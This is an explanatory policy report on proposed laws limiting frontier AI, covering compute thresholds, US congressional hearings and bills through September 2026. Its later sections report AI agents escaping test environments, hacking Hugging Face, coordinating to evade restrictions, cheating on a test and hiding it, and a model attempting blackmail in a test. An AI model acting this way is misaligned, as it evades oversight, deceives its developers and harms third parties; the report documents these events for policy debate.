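# Legislators and former officials backing binding limits on frontier AI development

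## What does it mean to back a binding limit on AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work. Since 2023, and in greater numbers since 2025, members of parliaments, members of the US Congress, retired military and security officials and former heads of state have publicly supported laws to restrain frontier AI. Their proposals range from requiring developers to publish their safety plans to imprisoning people who build a machine more intelligent than its makers.

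A binding limit is a legal rule on developing or deploying AI that carries a penalty if broken. A voluntary commitment carries no such penalty, and the company that made it can withdraw it. In 2023 Anthropic undertook to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, if the technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI also wrote about stopping development in such a case. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed these promises in a September 2026 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour them.

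Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. A law needs a more precise definition, and each bill has its own. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, defines it as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to have all three traits also qualifies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, defines it as a system that can either match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In the UK, the test in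 Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill is whether a system could neutralise or circumvent the human authorities responsible for national security. The passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons includes no comparison with the human mind.

A system that does most office work as well as people do but cannot alter itself would count as superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's definition, but not under Hawley and Blumenthal's. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence.

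### Seven measures, from mildest to strictest

The mildest measure is a transparency duty. California enacted one in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. If it discloses a risk and follows its framework, it may still release the model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty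 is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

An evaluation mandate adds a legal duty to have the model tested for dangerous abilities. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperates could deploy its system regardless of the test results. The Secretary of Energy would have to use the findings in a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and send it to Congress within 360 days.

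A kill-switch power lets the government order an AI system or a data centre to shut down. Sobel proposed one to the UK Parliament in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Regulations could let the Secretary of State give such an order on reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey, maintain secure communication channels and hold regular exercises, and failing to do so would be an offence. The Secretary of State would have to report any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed an operator's premises or systems for non-compliance, the operator could apply to the High Court. This measure's place in the ranking is debatable because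 a shutdown is drastic, but in ordinary times the power would burden a developer less than compulsory testing of every model.

Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a covered model without government permission. Officials can refuse, and going ahead without permission is a breach even if the model proves harmless. Sanders wrote a condition of this type into the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The halt in that bill could not end until Congress passed a law requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. That law would set any penalty for releasing a product without approval.

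A compute cap is a legal maximum on the computation that anyone may use to train or run a model. It leaves officials less to judge, because a developer that exceeds it breaks the law however careful its testing. Neither the California statute nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains a cap. Both use an amount of computation only to identify who has duties under them.

A moratorium, or pause, halts a defined activity until a set date or until a stated condition holds. Sanders's data centre bill would halt all building and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way. The halt would last until Congress had passed laws on product approval, workers' share of the gains, and the centres' effects on electricity bills, the environment and local communities, and had expressly ended the halt. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, but the bill contains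 no fine. The closest it comes to a penalty is a power to make future permits conditional on compliance, which makes it a borderline case of a binding limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a report with draft treaty text, proposes a much longer halt that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist.

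A ban has no built-in end. Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Their bill and Sobel's would also restrict precursors, which are abilities or traits, such as subverting shutdown commands, that the bills treat as steps towards superintelligence.

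### How a compute threshold works

Most of these measures need a way to identify the models they cover, preferably before anyone knows what a given model can do. Legislators have mostly chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. California and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower one, 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and its provider takes on extra duties.

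A simple formula gives a good estimate for the language models now in common use:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, typically words or parts of words. To process one token, a computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. In an official example given in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which fits the formula.

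Training a far larger model, with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13), would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. That is just above the American threshold and twelve times the European one. With half as many tokens, the same model would take 6 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the California statute. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could still push it over the threshold, because California counts that computation too.

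An outsider who does not know a model's number of parameters can estimate the operations used in training from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) describes both approaches in its guidelines for providers. In another of the EU examples that PPC Land lists, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s amount to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 4.9 × 10^14 a second for each chip. At that rate, training the trillion-parameter model would take 30,000 chips roughly three months. A company that rents out computing power would notice a customer of that size without seeing the customer's code.

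A large part of the appeal of a training compute threshold is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and know it before release. Third parties can potentially verify it, and it tracks cost, so the burden falls on the richest companies. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), who make these points in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, judge that other available measures do worse on these counts.

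But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability, a developer can reproduce the trillion-parameter model's performance with 6 × 10^25 operations and stay under the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that the link between training computation and ability has weakened, because developers now gain a good deal from computation that a model uses while answering and from training data that other models produce. They therefore recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and advise against treating any number as a lasting measure of danger.

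Legislators have dealt with the problem unevenly. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution of approval. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) provides for a review at least every two years that takes account of algorithmic and hardware efficiency, but the official in charge could only raise the threshold. Raising it would release ordinary models from the rules as computing gets cheaper, but would not bring in a dangerous model that needed less computation than the threshold.

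### What support costs the supporter

A politician can back any of these measures in several ways, and the easiest is to sign a public statement. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing it, drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Signatories endorsed an aim without having to accept a particular definition, fine or enforcement agency. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected that the statement lacked any detail on how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander was among those who replied that showing consensus gives people a reason to work out the detail.

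Signing a letter to a head of government is a bigger commitment for a legislator, particularly one from the governing party, because it names the person who should act and puts a disagreement with the leadership on record. Sponsoring a bill or an amendment is a bigger commitment still, because the sponsor adopts an exact text, including definitions and penalties that opponents will criticize. Eleven MPs joined Sobel in sponsoring the kill-switch amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The Labour members were asking their own government for a power it had not included in its bill.

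Voting is the form of support that can change the law, and it exposes a politician most because the record shows how each member voted. Few supporters get to vote on a binding limit. As of 3 June 2026, the House of Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that members voted on three amendments when the House debated the cyber security bill on 16 June. One of them, which would have required a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77. Sobel's separate ban bill is less likely to pass because it is a private member's bill, one brought by a member who is not a minister. Pinsent Masons note that such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

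Only sitting legislators can sponsor bills and vote on them, while former officials can only persuade, by signing letters, writing, testifying or calling old colleagues. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reports that Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was one of more than 200 people who called in September 2025 for international "red lines", meaning AI uses or behaviours that governments would agree to prohibit everywhere. Former officials have no seat to lose and no party managers to obey, so they are free to say what they think, but for the same reason their support doesn't show how legislators would vote.

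### From the pause letter to the summer of 2026

The first widely noticed demand for a halt came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. The laboratories did not pause. Three years later, Sanders quoted the letter at length in the findings of his data centre bill.

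The two big public appeals of 2025, the red lines call and the Statement on Superintelligence, came within weeks of each other. On 29 September, between the two appeals, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their evaluation bill in the Senate and California's transparency duty became law.

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that models under evaluation had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI's staff had not realised this until Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by unknown AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents of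 its own (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). It discovered a fourth in August. Meta reported a similar case.

How alarming these events were depends partly on their cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that Anthropic's models had not decided to break out, since their instructions described a simulation without internet access and a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Meta also blamed an error by a contractor, the testing firm Irregular. OpenAI's disclosures fit that explanation less well. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 of the company's agents worked out how to reach the internet on their own and coordinated to get round its restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Legislators who see mainly faulty test set-ups have grounds for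 stricter rules on testing, while those who see models acting against their developers' restrictions have grounds for a halt. In either case, the problems arose during testing, so a law that applied only at release would have come too late.

The text of Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, a day after OpenAI's announcement, so the bill must have been in preparation well before then and was not a response to it. Sanders and Casar, however, explicitly presented their ban bill as a response to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in their press release announcing it on 3 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

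## What have US hearings on pausing or licensing AI achieved?

No congressional hearing has yet led to a federal law that licenses AI developers or makes them pause. Hearings since 2023 have produced statements from company heads that senators can quote back to them, and detailed proposals from witnesses. A few senators have also drafted bills based on what they heard, at first mostly about liability for harm caused by AI systems.

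A hearing is a committee meeting at which members question invited witnesses, usually in public. Witnesses file long written statements and read out short ones, and then each member gets a few minutes to ask about anything. A senator drafting a bill can use the hearing to find out which provisions experts and companies would support. But a hearing cannot change the law. To advance a bill, the committee has to meet separately to amend and approve it, and the chair largely decides whether it does. Hearings do not bind companies either. A witness can legally back an idea and oppose it two years later, though knowingly lying under oath is a crime.

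A committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses the topic of a hearing and most of the witnesses. Members of the minority can invite a few witnesses but otherwise have to ask the chair. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters calling for hearings on the escaped agents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Committees can subpoena witnesses but normally invite them first, and some chief executives have declined.

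### Three hearings on licensing in 2023

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first three hearings. Blumenthal chaired it, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the hearing on 16 May 2023 with a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. The witnesses were OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes the industry.

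Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. Unlike the compute thresholds in later bills, this would require somebody to establish what a model can do before knowing whether its developer needs a licence. Altman also proposed that a US or global agency do the licensing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He cited the UN's nuclear agency as a precedent, while Marcus pointed to the Food and Drug Administration, according to the Associated Press (2023). Montgomery disagreed with both. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and none for the technology itself, so nobody would need permission to train a model.

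According to the law firm Pillsbury, Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham were among the senators who supported the idea of an agency at the hearing. Durbin also warned that the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down, which made it a poor match for a fast-moving technology.

The senators were less clear about what they wanted a licence to prevent. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, Blumenthal's own biggest worry, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Hawley's first questions were about election manipulation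 and the use of personal data to capture people's attention.

The second hearing to produce detailed proposals was on 25 July. The witnesses were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists five of the subcommittee's eleven members as present. Blumenthal said he had concluded the country needed a regulatory agency. He saw a bipartisan consensus forming on standards that included licensing for companies in "high-risk AI development". Seven companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House a few days earlier. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", and said the hearing was meant to prepare enforceable laws.

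The witnesses gave him a good deal to work with:

- Amodei said that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests, some of them run by third parties and national security experts, before release. He expected that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps for large-scale biological attacks. He also admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy.
- Bengio wanted licences for people and organizations, with a duty to evaluate and reduce potential harm. He also suggested that governments stop companies from publishing the weights of more large models, since anyone can cheaply retrain a published model for a harmful task.
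- Russell supported licensing, third-party testing and a national agency, and added a compulsory kill switch for any system that hacks into other machines or makes copies of itself.

Amodei's proposal went further than the evaluation bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced two years later. It would have barred the sale of models that failed his tests, while their bill sets no pass mark. Russell's trigger also looks far-sighted now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers and no American law required anyone to switch them off.

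Hawley spent much of his time on who owned the laboratories. He pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and said a world where a few corporations controlled AI was "the true nightmare". He also complained of "absolutely zero movement" towards bringing serious technology legislation to the Senate floor. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, feared that delay would lead to partisanship and then inaction.

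The hearings contributed to a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Blumenthal said he and Hawley wrote it after witnesses told them that the legal shield protecting social media companies should not cover AI. The bill would let people sue AI companies but would not require a licence or a test.

The subcommittee met again on 12 September, days after the two senators published a legislative framework centred on licensing. According to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, the witnesses were William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The next day the Senate majority leader held the first of a series of AI Insight Forums, where senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept. No licensing bill reached a vote.

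### Competition with China in 2025

In 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. In May he called a hearing on winning the AI race. All four witnesses came from industry: Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Cruz opened by attacking audits, risk assessments and even guidance documents, and called standards a "code word for regulation", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, recalled bills the committee had approved in the previous Congress to support AI standards and set up a certification scheme. They stalled before the session ended.

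Altman now rejected something he had suggested in 2023. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger thezvi, collects quotations and two accounts of the reversal, which differ on what he called "disastrous". According to a news summary, it was requiring developers to vet their systems before release. According to the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, it was government approval before release. The difference matters because a company can object to asking permission and still accept compulsory testing. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

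Altman gave a reason when Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether he wanted no rules at all. He replied that some policy was good, but that as he learned more about how the world works he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". The blogger's less flattering guess is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of a new administration. Both explanations could be true, and nothing said at the hearing shows which mattered more. Nobody there used Altman's 2023 testimony to make him explain which risks had shrunk since then.

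Some senators still asked about safeguards. Schatz asked about labelling AI-generated content, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about independent evaluations. But those who wanted fewer rules were setting the agenda. That month the House Energy and Commerce Committee included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in its budget proposal.

A month later, members of the House discussed losing control of AI in much more depth, at a hearing that was meant to be about rivalry with China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the June session under the title "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, and Mark Beall, a former defence official who argued that the race to superintelligence endangers every country in it.

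thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, describes what members did with them. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a film clip about a rogue AI army. He said that nobody should release artificial general intelligence, Chinese or American, "until we know it's safe", and announced that he was working on a bill to that effect. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark replied that safety testing could deal with such behaviour. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," said Dunn. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that conduct their own research, and Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement on the lines of the Geneva Conventions. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii raised superintelligence so late in her time that no witness could answer.

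The members disagreed on what followed from these fears. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, argued that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else, which is a reason to hurry. Asked whether safety would slow progress, Clark compared it to airbags and seat belts, which helped car makers sell more cars, while Mahnken thought too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Wildeford called the session the most serious discussion of general AI that Congress had held, but the blogger found that most of it was still about beating China. Both can be right, since Congress had said so little about the subject before. Nobody proposed a pause, and the closest proposal to a licence was Krishnamoorthi's condition for release.

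### From "Less Hype" to escaped agents

The Senate Commerce Committee's next notable AI hearing, on 3 March 2026, was about the technology's benefits. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness, titled it "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". Three of the four witnesses worked for companies, in medical imaging, robotics and industrial software. The fourth, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, asked for more federal research money. The closest anyone came to discussing limits was when Siemens's witness asked that any rules treat industrial AI separately from consumer AI. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* took the session as a sign that Congress meant to promote AI first and contain its risks second. The choice of witnesses made that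 emphasis almost inevitable. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had to make its case for formal safety standards in written comments.

Sanders had no committee to chair, so he organized his own event. Citizen Portal's *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity* (2026), an AI-written summary dated 30 April, describes a panel of American and Chinese scientists. The site files it under the Senate's health, education and labour committee, but it was almost certainly not a formal hearing, because that committee had a Republican chair and the summary mentions only Sanders asking questions. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal both said the risk of catastrophe was real, and Krueger called the situation an "acute crisis". The dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance said the public misunderstood the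 technology. Speakers cited the 2023 pause letter and compared the task ahead to Cold War arms control.

Sanders evidently wanted to show that cooperation with China was possible, but the panel is weak evidence on whether the Chinese government would accept a pause, because two or three scientists cannot commit it to anything. The panel's technical warning held up better. According to Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), the experts said that the main danger of losing control came from autonomous agents and that chatbots were a lesser concern. The Hugging Face breach became public less than three months later.

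In June, official committees were still mainly concerned with rivalry and security. On 4 June, a House Homeland Security subcommittee heard from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and others about AI and cybersecurity (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The majority's summary stressed American leadership in building and deploying frontier models.

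At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 11 June, the binding limits that members discussed were on chip sales to China. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, asked the chair, Tim Scott, to let the committee vote that month on three bipartisan bills, which would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China, restrict chip-making equipment and track smuggled chips. David Feith, a former Trump adviser, said Congress should pass all three. Scott replied to Warren by asking whether she was giving up the rest of her time. Warren's other subjects were jobs and the industry's debts. *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), a release from the committee's minority, describes the exchange and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, refused her invitation to testify.

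OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July changed the debate within days. Senate Commerce had scheduled a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks for the following week, and Cantwell, who had spoken mostly about research funding in May 2025, used her time to ask for federal testing of frontier models. She wanted the national laboratories to lead it, with their biologists and nuclear weapons experts, and opposed letting companies certify themselves. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a witness, agreed that the country did not accept "paperwork" as the answer to dangers on this scale in any other field, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

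The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced Sanders's next event, a private one-hour session for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be Tegmark, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. A pause was on the agenda, and no AI company was on the list of speakers. A private session lets senators ask naive questions and voice doubts about their own party's position, but it leaves no transcript to hold them to. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders unveiled his superintelligence ban on 23 September. He had already announced the bill on 3 September, so the briefing cannot have inspired it and was at most an attempt to win over colleagues.

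### The "Rogue AI" hearing of September 2026

Hawley held his own hearing on 30 September, as chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that formally covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He invited Altman, who declined. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, reported that Altman had been due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, in late July. So Altman was open to talking to senators, but not at this hearing.

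The hearing put a detailed account of the breach on the public record. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). But another witness, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, complained that the company had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never became public.

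Kokotajlo made the proposal closest to a pause. He estimated an even chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, after which people would depend on AI-written explanations to follow what their own systems were doing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half their computing power for AI research and development. He proposed cutting that share to, say, 10 percent, which would slow the race to automate research and free the rest for customers and safety work. Unlike a compute cap, this would let a company use as much computing power as it liked for other purposes. It would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to know what each job on a company's chips was for. He said that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not done so, and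 that the government should step in.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for certain serious harms even if it was not careless. Strict liability also interested Hawley, who said, "if you break it, you pay for it."

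The senators disagreed about China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had the same worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its economy. He had a point about agents that escape, which Beijing has every reason to control. But he did not answer Ernst's objection, which was about capable systems that stay under control and that Beijing would want.

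LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the heads of leading AI laboratories visited President Trump on the same day, and that several signed up to a voluntary testing scheme. Antitrust law may stop competitors from agreeing to slow down together, and Hawley attacked the companies for seeking an exemption from it. "No to them colluding any further," he said. Refusing the exemption would make such an agreement riskier, and he did not propose a compulsory slowdown instead. After the hearing, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others.

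### Did Congress change its mind, or its chairs?

The titles and witness lists of these hearings fit the common account that Congress was interested in restraint in 2023, in competition in 2025, and partly in restraint again in 2026. The account is less reliable on what members think, because the hearings involved different members. All three 2023 hearings took place in one subcommittee led by two senators who wanted licensing, and Cruz would probably have run a different hearing that year. China also came up in 2023, when Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the chip supply chain and keep America's lead. House members asked about loss of control in June 2025, a year before the escapes.

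Following individuals gives a better test. Altman did change, and may have changed again. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules built around requirements it said it already met. This still fell short of a licence that an agency could revoke. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell became more insistent after the breach. Hawley hardly changed. In 2023 he distrusted the companies and wanted to let people sue them, and three years later he wanted much the same, with criminal penalties added.

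In 2023, Blumenthal and Altman discussed requiring permission before release. The renewed discussion of restraint in September 2026 was mostly about outside access during development and liability after harm. Liability is easier for a divided committee to support because it does not require creating a new agency or deciding which models are too dangerous to build. But it works only if someone survives to sue, so it is a poor remedy for the catastrophes that Kokotajlo and Bengio described.

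Responsibility for AI is also split among the Judiciary, Commerce, Banking and Homeland Security committees. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a single committee from both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research.

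## Which US bills would require testing or approval of advanced AI?

The federal proposals that stop short of a ban differ mainly in when the government would step in. Two Senate frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, would have required developers to get a licence before release. The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill of September 2025 would require them to submit to government tests, but officials could not fail a model. Two House bills from the summer of 2026 would apply later. One would allow a shutdown after a serious incident, and the other would set standards for tracking AI agents inside an organization's network. None of these proposals has become law. *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of AI bills by the law firm Steptoe, last updated in August, lists only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

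### The licensing frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of September 2023 was a short outline, not a bill. It proposed an independent oversight body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models (its example was GPT-4) and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed developers would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment, handle data properly and report incidents, and the body could have audited them. Facial recognition systems can be quite small, so the framework would have covered many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

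Four other senators proposed a narrower version in April 2024: Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. Their framework covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or meant for certain dangerous fields. It addressed the risks of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. A developer would have had to notify the government before training, guard the model against theft, and obtain a licence before release. The licence would have determined how widely the developer could share the model, so a low-risk model might have qualified for open publication. Officials could not have refused a licence on the grounds that a model threatened jobs.

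The four did not settle on an agency to issue the licences. They introduced a related bill in December 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

### What the 2025 evaluation bill would require

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) uses the same 10^26 threshold but does not require a licence. Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for commercial use counts as a developer, so a single model can have several developers. The Secretary of Energy could request from each of them anything the testing programme needs, including code, training data and weights.

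The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set the programme up. Its red teams, testers who act as attackers, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or hostile states. Their jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, would have to be at least as good as those the model would face in real life. Where feasible, independent assessors would also run classified evaluations. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding for any of this.

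The testers would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the people in charge, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Some of the definitions are very broad. Loss of control includes any deviation from rules set by a system's operators, so a customer service chatbot that swears against instructions would qualify. This breadth matters little at first because the tests have no pass mark, but it would matter a lot if Congress later copied the definition into a licensing law.

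The department's plan for permanent oversight would have to cover standards, certification and licensing. It would also have to outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding needed to run the system. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A separate list of the programme's tasks mentions nationalization, meaning a state takeover of a company or its technology. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, officials would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill doesn't give anyone the power to nationalize, so Congress would have to pass another law first.

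### One developer from training to release

Under the bill, a company would not need to register or get permission before training a trillion-parameter model with about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a run of about 95 days on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

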